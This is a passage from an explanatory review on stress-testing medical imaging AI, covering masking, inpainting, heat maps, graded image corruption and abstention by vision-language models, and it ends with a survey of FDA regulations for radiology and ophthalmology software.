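*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, which introduced the swap score, also included a masking test. The test used 452 questions about findings that were present and that radiologists had marked with a box. The researchers blacked out the box, then an area of the same size in a far corner, then one at a matched position, usually the mirror image across the chest. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

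| System | Finding hidden | Sham mask in corner | Sham mask at matched position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |

Masking the marked region changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers, but a sham mask, a black patch at the matched position, changed 13.5%. Most of the effect may therefore have little to do with the finding.

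The image-only classifier, which had the best swap score, kept about 94% of its correct answers when the finding was hidden. Two features of the test could explain part of this apparently poor result. Some films had several marked boxes and the mask covered only one, although the classifier still lost only 7.4% of its correct answers on films with a single box. A yes-or-no answer also changes only if the score crosses the cut-off, so the test can miss a large fall in the score. Comparing AUCs would avoid this second problem, but it requires healthy films, and this set had none.

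The position of the sham mask also matters. Fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) often affects both lungs, so a mirrored mask can hide real disease. For oedema, the matched sham changed between 33% and 58% of the vision-language models' correct answers. A corner mask avoids the disease but may be too easy a comparison, because corners are often nearly empty. A region as large as both lungs leaves no room elsewhere on the film for a sham of the same size.

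### X-rays without lungs and skin without moles

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, studied the datasets used for early COVID-19 classifiers, where the source of an X-ray often revealed its label. They covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, then trained a network to identify which of four collections the X-ray came from. The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and 0.999 for some. A classifier tested on those collections could therefore have scored very well without detecting COVID-19.

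In a second experiment, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 films from others, then tested it with negative films from a collection not used in training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. We should expect low values from films that don't show the lungs, so the fall suggests that the network had mostly learned to recognise the collections. The lowest values, which were below chance, came from a collection of children's X-rays. These films were so unlike the other negative films that the network probably classified them as COVID-19.

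Maguolo and Nanni point out that their method gives only a minimum estimate of how well a network can recognise the source. The square that hides the lungs also hides any differences between scanners in the middle of the film.

Bissoto and colleagues removed the evidence from skin images in stages. They first blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette, which still showed whether the border was irregular. They then covered the silhouette with a black box, which still showed roughly how large the lesion was. Finally, they made every box at least 250 pixels wide and high in a 299-pixel image, so it covered about 70% of the image. They trained and tested a new network at each stage.

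Performance fell at each of the first two stages, but even the final version had a higher AUC than the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved on a separate set of 100 complete images. That comparison is weak because the dermatologists assessed different images. The AUC being well above 50% with almost nothing but healthy skin visible is more informative. The pattern persisted when the team trained on one collection and tested on another, so the two collections may share a shortcut. The images may still have revealed something about lesion size, though, because lesions too big for the standard box had a larger one.

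Both studies trained new networks on the masked images. Their results show that the part left visible contained enough information to predict the label, which is a finding about the dataset. To learn whether an existing device uses that information, the tester has to give that device masked images.

### Chest X-rays and eye photographs

*Mask of Truth* trained separate networks on complete chest X-rays, X-rays with the lungs hidden, and X-rays with only the lungs visible, then tested every network on every type of image. The study used 93,203 X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection and covered five diagnoses. Each masked version came in two forms, one following the exact outline of the lungs and one using a rectangular box around them.

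Networks trained and tested with the whole box hidden, which removes much of the film, still had AUCs of at least 0.74. For all five diagnoses, networks trained on complete films did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, whereas a sound device should do the reverse. With only the lungs visible, these networks were near or below chance for atelectasis, pneumonia and fluid around the lung.

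The same procedure gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors can detect from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The networks in this table were trained and tested on the same type of photograph.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |
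| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |

The networks did poorly without the disc and reasonably well with it, so the AUCs did not suggest a shortcut. But a network could still rely on the disc's size, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at the size of the pale cup at the centre of the disc relative to the whole disc. To test for reliance on disc size, the researchers enlarged the masks for either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma, but not both. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there.

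The enlargement added no information about the disease, so the network was responding to the mask. It is less clear that the network trained on complete photographs uses disc size, because the test did not include it. Even the disc-only network may have reacted to something other than size, because enlarging the mask exposes a thin ring of retina around the disc that was absent from its training images.

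### Two ways a mask can mislead

Masking can push the AUC in either direction for reasons unrelated to the disease.

A masked image is unlike anything in the device's training data. A network's calculations at one point in an image depend on the surrounding pixels, so a hard black edge can disturb its response to tissue that is still visible. The AUC may then fall even if the mask hides nothing the device needs. This affects how much weight to give the chest X-ray results in *Mask of Truth*. Networks trained on images showing only the lungs did well on such images, so the lungs contained useful evidence. The networks trained on complete X-rays may have failed on the lung-only images because they had never learned to use that evidence, or because the black surround disrupted them.

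The paper's comparison of embeddings gives some support to the second explanation. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, complete films averaged 0.90 against their lungless versions and 0.76 against their lungs-only versions. Removing everything but the lungs therefore changed the embeddings more than removing the lungs did. This evidence is not conclusive, because a network that relied on the borders would show the same pattern.

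The second problem is that a mask fitted to the patient's anatomy can leak the label through its shape, which raises the AUC. A black rectangle fitted to a mole shows how large the mole is, and melanomas tend to be larger. The outline of the lungs follows the edge of the heart, so it can reveal an enlarged heart even when every pixel inside the outline is black.

If the AUC falls when the tester hides the region, the device may need that region or may handle black patches badly, and a sham mask helps to tell which. If the AUC stays high, unfamiliar images would not plausibly explain it, which leaves a shortcut, real evidence outside the mask, or a leak through the mask's shape. Using one fixed shape for every patient, as Maguolo and Nanni did, rules out such a leak. If the mask has to follow the anatomy, the tester can train a simple classifier on the silhouettes alone. An AUC well above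 0.5 would show that the shapes carry information about the diagnosis.

### Retraining on masked images

Training a new network on masked images makes the masks familiar, but the result no longer describes the original device. With the usual evidence hidden, the new network may learn a shortcut that the original never used. Retraining also requires the training data and the model's code, so a manufacturer can do it but a hospital or an outside laboratory usually can't.

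Another reason developers retrain is to build a product that uses only the lungs, though this can reduce accuracy. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, prepared more than 79,500 X-rays in three ways and trained a COVID-19 classifier on each. The version that used only the lung region was the least accurate, at 91.5%, although they considered it the most explainable. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts, and losing that part would be an improvement.

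A looser mask can hide part of the image without lowering performance. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a network's average AUC did not differ significantly between training on complete X-rays and training on X-rays masked with a wide margin around the lungs. But a wide margin can also leave lettering and tubes visible.

Masking part of an image cannot remove a shortcut that is spread across the whole image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) distinguishes localised shortcuts, such as a coloured square, from diffuse ones, such as a uniform pattern of noise. If one hospital's scanner leaves a characteristic noise pattern, it also appears inside the lungs. A network trained only on lungs could use that pattern and still pass a test in which only the lungs are visible.

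### Filling the gap with plausible tissue

Another solution is to replace the hidden region with realistic healthy tissue. The device then receives an ordinary-looking image, with no black shape that could reveal the label. *Mask of Truth* describes image generators that can do this, including one that lets the user mark which areas to change and which to keep, and describe the change in words.

Using a generator gives the tester a second model to check. The generator may leave part of the lesion behind, as the editing software sometimes did for Gurram and colleagues. It may also restore the disease, because it fills a gap with whatever usually goes with the surroundings. If those include a chest drain, the most plausible filling might be a collapsed lung. Someone qualified therefore has to look at a sample of the edited images, which makes the test slower and more expensive than drawing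 black boxes.

*RoentMod* (2025) instead used a generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, and measured how the scores for other diseases changed. In every model tested, adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. Adding oedema, for example, changed the score for hernia, which is hard to justify medically. But some lung diseases do occur together or look alike, so a changed score is not always evidence of a shortcut.

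### Sensitivity to the image frame

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to remove this dependence on the surroundings, which the paper calls framing sensitivity and measures as the share of a saliency map that falls outside the lungs. During training, a second network compares the classifier's saliency maps with real lung outlines, and the classifier is penalized when the two are easy to tell apart.

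For DenseNet-121, a common network, the share outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 0.898 to 0.926. However, the training directly rewarded lung-shaped heat maps, so better heat maps do not prove that the network depends less on the frame. Masking the frame and measuring the AUC again would be a more independent check.

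The gain in F1 is also uncertain. The team added rotated, flipped and blurred copies to the smaller disease groups before splitting the data into training and test halves, so versions of the same film could have ended up in both. All the films came from one public collection.

A follow-up, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also addresses what the network uses inside the lungs. The researchers blurred the lungs to weaken texture, shuffled square tiles to disrupt shape, and halved the brightness. They penalised the network if one of these changes affected its score much more than the others. Altering features could help with cases like the optic disc, where the network uses the right region but perhaps the wrong feature. But equal reliance on texture, shape and brightness is a questionable goal,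 since some diseases show up mainly as a change in brightness.

The two papers also give reason to doubt the measure itself. With the same formula and collection of films, the share of a conventionally trained DenseNet-121's heat map inside the lungs is 67.5% in the first paper and 90.4% in the second. The difference may come from how the researchers produced the heat maps. Batchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that a network can attend to the lungs without relying on relevant evidence.

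### Why heat maps are not a substitute

Heat maps are attractive because they need no outlines and no altered images, and a doctor can look at one for each patient. One widely used method, Grad-CAM, starts from the last layer of the network, which describes the image as a coarse grid. For many networks, the method gives each grid position $(u,v)$ a value $M(u,v)$, and these values satisfy

$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(z-b),$$

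where $z$ is the network's raw score for the disease, $b$ is a constant, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The displayed map keeps only the positive values. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image, and it is not a separate check on whether the score is right. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which usually lies in the chest just as it does for a correct finding.

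The researchers tested two networks on 25,554 chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from sites in California and Vietnam. On a benchmark of 520 findings, the brightest point of the better network's heat map fell inside the marked area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this separated correct positive results from false alarms. For the better network, the AUC was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 in California and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's confidence separated the two groups better in all three places, and adding the heat-map measure to a confidence-based detector never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01.

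This experiment tested whether heat maps reveal errors, which is slightly different from revealing shortcuts. A more direct method is to train a network on images with a known, planted shortcut and check whether the explanations expose it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested three classes of explanation this way. The explanations revealed the planted shortcut only some of the time, even when the researchers used them specifically to look for it.

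*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached the more favourable conclusion that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a planted signal. The two results are compatible, because a statistical comparison of many explanations may detect a difference that a doctor looking at one heat map would miss.

*Mask of Truth* used SHAP because earlier research had found it better than Grad-CAM at exposing shortcuts in medical images. SHAP covers small patches of the image in many combinations and measures how the score changes. This is a form of masking, so unfamiliar black patches can distort its results too. SHAP showed that a network was using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, a shortcut that a doctor can easily recognise. In other films, it highlighted patches at the edge with nothing visible in them to explain why. A tester could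 follow up the pacemaker finding by masking the pacemakers in many films and measuring how far the scores fall, but an unexplained patch is much harder to follow up.

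## Degrading the input by measured steps

A device can pass the removal, swap and masking tests and still fail on a poor scan. Suppose it detects fluid around the lung by using the correct part of a sharp image. If the next patient also has fluid but moves during the exposure, the device may miss it and report a clear chest with its usual confidence. A corruption test checks for this failure by degrading the same image in steps.

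### Realistic faults

The table groups common faults by where they arise and shows how a tester can simulate each one.

| Source | Fault | How to simulate it | What grows with each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Motion | Smear the image along a line or, for MRI, combine data from slightly different head positions | Distance moved |
| Acquisition | Noise | Add a random amount to each pixel | Size of the random amounts |
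| Acquisition | Wrong exposure | Multiply the brightness | The multiplier |
| Acquisition | Metal in the body | Insert a metal object into the raw CT data and rebuild the scan | Size of the object |
| Processing | Compression | Save the image as a lower-quality JPEG | Amount of compression |
| Processing | Wrong contrast window | Display the wrong range of CT values as greys | Distance from the right range |
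| Processing | Resizing | Shrink the image, then enlarge it again | How far it shrinks |
| Transfer | Missing slices | Delete slices from the scan | Number deleted |
| Transfer | Wrong orientation | Rotate or flip the image | Angle |
| Transfer | Wrong series | Substitute another series from the same study | Nothing; the series is right or wrong |

Most published benchmarks use single two-dimensional images, so they can't test for missing slices, although incomplete scans have already led to device recalls.

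Text inputs can be damaged too. When *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) deleted characters from questions about medical images, a model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.5%. Adding unrelated sentences had a slightly larger effect.

### Setting the steps

Noise is the easiest fault to define exactly, and some standards for heart monitors already include tests with added noise. For an image whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a tester could use

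$$x_s(i)=\mathrm{clip}\big(x(i)+\sigma_s\,\varepsilon_i\big),\qquad \sigma_s=0.02,\;0.04,\;0.08,\;0.16,\;0.32.$$

Here $x(i)$ is the original brightness of pixel $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma_s$ sets the amount of noise at severity $s$, which ranges from 1 to 5. The clip function turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. At severity 2, about two thirds of the pixels change by less than 4% of the range from black to white. At severity 5, the typical change is 32%, which would hide most faint signs of disease.

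These five values are only an illustration. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) used the same formula with 13 noise levels followed by a completely black image. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) gives a brightness example in which the multiplier rises from 1.1 at severity 1 to 1.9 at severity 5.

The tester also has to choose the processing stage at which to add the fault. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise, so noise added before this step does less damage than noise added after it. When Hao and Floresca moved the degradation to after the resizing, the point at which the model became unreliable shifted by one or two steps. Scanner noise should therefore be added before any processing.

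A severity number has no clinical meaning by itself, and severity 3 for noise may do much more damage than severity 3 for blur. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, dealt with this by showing three radiologists a continuous range of each fault. The radiologists marked the last point at which the diagnostic features were intact and the point at which diagnosis was difficult but still possible. Those two points became the benchmark's mild and severe grades. A complete test also needs a third grade, for images that radiologists can't read at all.

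### Acceptable responses

A device handles a degraded image acceptably if it gives a stable, correct answer, answers with a warning about image quality, or abstains. A confident error, meaning a wrong answer without a warning, is unacceptable.

Whether a device should answer, warn or abstain depends on how well radiologists can still read the image. If the diagnostic features are intact, the device should normally give the same answer as before without a warning, because unnecessary warnings waste time and lead people to ignore them. If diagnosis is difficult but feasible, a warning or an abstention is reasonable. If the image is unreadable, the device should abstain, and the tester should count even a correct answer without a warning as a failure, because it is no better than a lucky guess.

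*Loud or Silent?* (2026), a study of heart models that combine ultrasound with electrical tracings, makes a similar distinction for missing inputs. It calls a failure loud if the output shows uncertainty that a monitor could catch, and silent if the model is wrong but its score is far from the cut-off.

### A severity curve

The table shows invented results for two devices that answer a yes-or-no question about the same 1,000 images at each severity. Half the correct answers are "yes", so guessing would get about 500 right. Both devices always answer but can attach a warning. Suppose radiologists consider the diagnostic features intact up to severity 2, diagnosis difficult at severities 3 and 4, and the images unreadable at severity 5.

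| Severity | Right answers, both devices | Device A: warnings | Device A: errors without a warning | Device B: warnings | Device B: errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 900 | 30 | 85 | 30 | 85 |
| 1 | 890 | 60 | 80 | 35 | 95 |
| 2 | 860 | 170 | 65 | 45 | 120 |
| 3 | 780 | 420 | 50 | 60 | 190 |
| 4 | 650 | 760 | 40 | 80 | 310 |
| 5 | 520 | 950 | 15 | 100 | 430 |

Both devices have the same accuracy at each severity, falling from 90% to 52%, but their confident errors move in opposite directions. At severity 4, device A makes 40 confident errors and device B makes 310. If a radiologist rereads every image with a warning, device A is much safer on poor scans, although the radiologist has to reread 760 of them.

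At severity 2, where the images are still good enough for radiologists, device A attaches 170 warnings, 95 of them to correct answers. At severity 5, it gives 50 answers without a warning. All 50 count as failures, including the 35 that are right by luck. Device B has 900 such failures.

A tester needs to report accuracy, confident errors and unnecessary warnings at every level of severity. If the tester reported only confident errors, a device that warned about every image would look ideal.

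### Whether a warning means anything

A warning is useful only if it appears more often when the device is wrong. A vision-language model's stated confidence does not reliably provide such a warning. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) looked for a confidence cut-off that would select trustworthy answers about brain MRI. In four models, confidence depended more on which answer the model gave than on whether the answer was right. For two of the models, at an allowed error rate of 20%, accepting every "tumor" answer covered more images than any confidence cut-off.

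Software can also calculate uncertainty from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. This works better, but it can fail on the worst images. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which did not use medical images, found such a measure useful under mild to moderate degradation, but in low light accuracy collapsed while the measured confidence stayed high. The paper recommends checking image quality before the model runs.

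A separate check of this kind can add little processing time. The detector in *Detect Before You Leap*, which compares the image with the question before the model answers, added about 6.5%. Its simplest version let through about 10% of invalid images. That test used black and unrelated images, so it doesn't show how well the detector would handle a real scan that is partly degraded.

### Early tests on image classifiers

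Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. The researchers then rotated and flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes caused wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. A mole has no right way up, so a rotated photograph is just as readable as the original and should get the same prediction.

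The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, but some lesions had scores close to the cut-off and others had scores that changed much more. In one set of 101 lesions, the scores of 16 crossed the cut-off. Training the networks on images altered in these ways had not solved the problem.

Young and colleagues also had 79 lesions that clinic staff had photographed more than once in the same setting. For 24 of them (30%), the network's prediction changed between photographs. This is stronger evidence than the altered images because the differences between the photographs were real. The network was also overconfident on that clinic's images, where its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7% but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

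Di Salvo and colleagues widened the testing to 12 datasets and nine types of medical image, from chest X-rays to microscope slides. They chose faults to suit each type, such as air bubbles on slides and black corners in skin images. They averaged accuracy across classes, so a network couldn't score well just by always giving the most common answer. DenseNet-121 fell from 79.8% on clean images to 59.4% on degraded ones, while a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. A buyer who tested only clean images would have slightly preferred DenseNet-121.

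These experiments established the method, but they tested only research models, several with designs that were already old, so they are not evidence about the image-only devices now on sale.

### Tests on vision-language models

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested accuracy and warnings about image quality separately. They took 200 images each from brain MRI, retinal scans and chest X-rays, half normal and half diseased, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Each fault had a weak version that left the image readable and a strong version meant to make it unreadable, for which the model should have pointed out the poor quality.

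| Images | Accuracy on originals | Relative change with weak faults | Strong faults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal scans | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

The low rates in the last column are partly due to the choice of faults. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI images with strong noise but none with strong rotation. A rotated scan is still readable once it is turned back, so missing the rotation is less serious than the average suggests. On the weakly degraded images, the scoring also counted refusals and complaints about quality as wrong answers, which penalises cautious models.

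The effect of the answer format is more worrying for hospital software. For one severe fault in MRI, another version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of images when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when it had to return only a category. OpenAI saw the same effect with missing charts. The test should therefore use the product's own output format as well as its prompt.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, MedQ-Deg, is larger, with 40 models, 18 kinds of fault and 24,894 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3.6 percentage points across the mild and severe grades. Even if the mild faults had no effect, the severe ones would have lowered accuracy by only about seven points on average. That is a real loss, but hardly the "cliff effect" that Liu and colleagues describe, in which models tolerate mild faults and then collapse. Motion and scanner-specific artefacts did the most damage, and changes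 in brightness and contrast did the least.

To measure confidence, Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and calculated how consistent the answers were. Consistency stayed high as accuracy fell, so the gap between them widened in every model. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, since a model can be consistent without being certain. The widening is better evidence, because it means repeating the question would not have revealed the loss of accuracy.

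Hao and Floresca followed individual cases through every step of degradation and gave the model an explicit option to abstain. They began with questions that the model MedGemma answered correctly and confidently on clean images. They then found the first severity at which its share of confident, correct answers was no higher than a model could get by always giving the same answer. The table shows MedGemma's responses at that severity as shares of all cases.

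| Images | Fault | Still answered | Wrong | Wrong with low measured uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | Noise | 64.8% | 37.9% | 16.8% |
| Eye photographs | Blur | 16.0% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100% | 63.6% | 9.0% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100% | 65.0% | 17.1% |
| Radiology questions | Noise | 84.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Radiology questions | Blur | 86.7% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

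MedGemma never abstained on the skin images, although it was wrong on nearly two thirds of them. Most of those wrong answers had high measured uncertainty, so software could have used it to add warnings. At higher levels of blur, this would no longer have worked, because 78.5% of the wrong answers about skin lesions had low uncertainty.

Even the good result for blurred eye photographs depends on how the breaking point is chosen. With a different method, the share still answered rose from 16.0% to 71.9%. Offering a model a way to abstain also doesn't mean that it will use it sensibly. MedGemma abstained on every completely black image in the eye test when the option to abstain came last in the list, and on none when it came first or in the middle. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in their exam questions with "Unknown", accuracy rose by five to eight points, probably because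 the models treated "Unknown" as an easy option to rule out.

Models also have trouble noticing mild degradation and transfer faults, such as an image in the wrong orientation. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) tested 23 models on judging image quality and found that they were especially far behind human experts when the degradation was mild. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to check whether images showed the right anatomy, in the right orientation and from a plausible viewpoint. The models were unreliable at this, and several reported problems in normal images.

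Newer versions have since replaced most of the commercial models used in these tests. Current models may do better, but their success with blank images doesn't show that they would detect when motion has hidden a small tumour.

### Simulated and real faults

A model might perform well on simulated noise but fail on noise from a real scanner. Most tests add faults one at a time, but real faults often occur together, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

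Liu and colleagues checked their simulations against 2,000 questions about real degraded images. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, which suggests that simulated faults are good enough for comparing models. The similar rankings don't show that simulated faults predict how much accuracy a model will lose, because a generally better model would probably rank higher on both.

Real poor-quality images also have a drawback. Very ill patients find it harder to keep still, so a set of blurred scans may contain more serious disease than a set of sharp ones. If accuracy differs on the blurred scans, the tester can't tell how much of the difference comes from the blur. Simulation avoids this problem because the patient and the diagnosis stay the same. Repeat images of the same patient, like those in the skin study, share this advantage and contain real faults, but they are harder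 to collect. A sensible test would use simulation for the severity curve and a smaller set of real poor-quality images to check it.

### From one fault to another

Robustness to one fault is weak evidence of robustness to others. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on degraded images, and its average AUC on degraded test images rose by 0.092 when the training included the same kinds of fault. The gain was 0.040 when the training left out the category of fault being tested, about the same as from a standard set of general image alterations. A manufacturer that knows which faults a test contains can therefore train its device for them and get a better result than the device would on unfamiliar faults. Keeping some of the faults secret would reduce this advantage.

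The most damaging fault also depends on the task. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), when models had to mark where something was in an image, compression and noise lowered scores the most, by about 33 points each. When the models answered questions, motion blur and ordinary blur lowered scores the most, by about eight points. A test should therefore use the product's actual task and the faults likely to occur where hospitals will use it.

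### False robustness

A model that ignores its input gives the most misleading result, because degrading an image can't change an answer that never depended on it. In Hao and Floresca's test, the answers to 37 of 128 radiology questions stayed correct at every noise level and on the final black image. They point out that this "is not a robustness result". The correct answer was "no" in 34 of those 37 cases, and "no" was also MedGemma's most common answer to a black image.

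In *MedFM-Robust*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy when answering questions about clean images (67.0%) and the largest fall when the images were degraded, 36.1 points. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points, but a version of it trained to locate things in images, which can't be done from the question alone, fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because locating something needs finer detail and the extra training changed the model, but it is a reason to check whether MedGemma lost so little because it wasn't using the images much when it answered the questions.

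The small average loss in MedQ-Deg could have the same explanation. Radiologists removed questions that seemed easy to answer from the text, but models can use clues that clinicians miss, as GPT-5 did on Gu and colleagues' exam questions.

A removal test makes the numbers easier to interpret. Let $A_0$ be accuracy on clean images, $A_s$ accuracy at severity $s$, and $A_\varnothing$ accuracy without the image. The share of the image's contribution that the fault destroys is

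$$L_s=\frac{A_0-A_s}{A_0-A_\varnothing}.$$

Suppose a model scores 0.86 on clean images, 0.82 on noisy ones and 0.78 with no image. Noise removes four of the eight points the image added, so $L_s=0.5$. A second model scores 0.86, 0.76 and 0.50. It loses ten of the 36 points the image added, so $L_s$ is about 0.28. The second model looks less robust on accuracy alone, but it keeps a larger share of its gain from the image. If $A_0$ and $A_\varnothing$ are nearly equal, the formula becomes unstable, and the tester should conclude that the questions are unsuitable for measuring robustness. The formula also requires a model that answers when the image is missing. For a model that abstains, or for an image-only device, the tester can run the swap test at each severity and check whether the answer still follows the replacement image.

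Neither calculation detects a shortcut inside the image. Blur can erase a faint pneumonia long before it erases a large metal letter at the edge of the film, so a device that uses the letter may have a flatter severity curve than one that uses the lungs. The tester should mask the letter before degrading the film.

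## What the FDA asks for and what authorised devices have shown

No law required the experiments described so far. But a manufacturer that wants to sell a device in the United States must give the FDA evidence that it works, and the type of evidence depends on how risky and how new the device is.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Software that marks, scores or prioritises findings on scans is usually in Class II.

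Most of this software reaches the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer compares its device with a similar one already on sale, known as the predicate, and the FDA clears the new device if it finds the two substantially equivalent. A device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA then writes a regulation for the new type of device, and other manufacturers can later use the device as a predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

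In April 2026, the FDA cleared 26 AI devices through the 510(k) route and authorised one through De Novo, according to a monthly count by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics (*April 2026*, 2026). Fifteen of the 27 were for radiology.

Comparing a device with its predicate shows only the differences that the test can detect. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, the system that read the fluid and the system that read the tag in the corner had the same sensitivity and specificity. If the first were already on sale and served as the predicate, those figures alone would make the second look equivalent.

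### Special controls for imaging software

Class II devices usually have to meet special controls, which are requirements in the regulation for that type of device. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, groups them by medical specialty. The table draws on its *Diagnostic Devices* subparts for radiology and ophthalmology, as they stood in August 2026.

| Regulation | What the software does | Main performance evidence |
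|---|---|---|
| 892.2055 | Takes measurements from scans, with a plan for future updates | Accuracy on data independent of the training data |
| 892.2060 | Assesses whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer | Clinicians do better with the software; results for the software alone |
| 892.2070 | Marks possible abnormalities for a clinician to check | Clinicians do better with the software |
| 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Effective triage, such as faster review; results for the software alone |
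| 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises disease | Results for the software alone, including location; clinicians do better with it |
| 886.1100 | Screens eye images for retinal disease | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values; variation between users and cameras |

None of these regulations requires the manufacturer to test the software with the image missing, blank, swapped for another patient's, masked in some regions, or corrupted. Some of their provisions could still expose a device that misuses its input.

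The provision most useful for finding shortcuts, which appears in all five radiology regulations, requires enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate the software's performance in each one. The regulations' examples include groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and by how the scanner acquired the image. A confounder is a factor linked both to the disease and to something else the software can detect. The hospital was a confounder in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. A manufacturer that applied this provision strictly would report separate results for each scanner model, and for collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain.

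However, the regulations don't list the confounders to check for each disease, so the manufacturer has to think of them. Nobody had labelled the drains in the NIH test set until Oakden-Rayner went through the films. The regulations require an estimate for each group but don't set a minimum, although an FDA reviewer could object to a poor result.

Three of the regulations require evidence that clinicians do better with the software than without it. This requirement is sensible, but it is a weak check for shortcuts. If the software identifies diseased films by their lettering, clinicians who follow its advice will score better as long as the lettering correlates with disease in the test set.

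The requirement in 892.2090 to test location is more promising, at least for software that reports where a finding is. A system that relies on a tag in the corner of the image has no information about where the fluid is, so it should do badly. But one that detects chest drains might still pass, because the drain is usually on the same side as the collapsed lung.

Image quality gets less attention. In the radiology regulations, the phrase "poor image quality" appears only under labelling, as an example of when the device may fail. A manufacturer could satisfy this with a general warning, since the regulations do not require it to measure how much accuracy falls or at what level of blur. The triage regulation also requires the label to describe the requirements for input images. This helps a hospital route images correctly, but does not show what the software does with images that do not meet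 those requirements.

The retinal regulation goes further. The manufacturer has to document how the camera affects performance, set minimum specifications for it, and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. It has to train users to take good images and test whether the training works. It also has to include measures to manage the failure of any subsystem that could lead to an incorrect patient report. An empty file from the camera would seem to be such a failure, so a careful manufacturer would plan for it, but the regulation does not prescribe a test of these measures.

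The regulation for software that measures liver iron from MRI scans (892.1001) sets a small precedent for checking inputs. It requires the software's labelling to include instructions for "acceptance testing of images prior to processing". Such a test could reject a blank or badly blurred scan before the software measured anything.

Missing inputs could also come up in the software documentation. Four of the radiology regulations require a hazard analysis, in which the manufacturer lists what could go wrong, and a system-level test protocol with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer that lists a lost image as a hazard will probably test for it, but the regulations don't mention this hazard, so a manufacturer could overlook it.

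### Guidance that is still a draft

The FDA uses guidance documents to explain what a good submission contains. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to the FDA's announcement, the draft recommends what manufacturers should document and covers device design, development, deployment and maintenance.

The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which covers documents it intends to publish if it has the resources. Anything the draft recommends on robustness or confounding is therefore still a proposal. Final guidance would carry more weight with manufacturers, but it would not bind them either, because they could use another method that satisfies the law.

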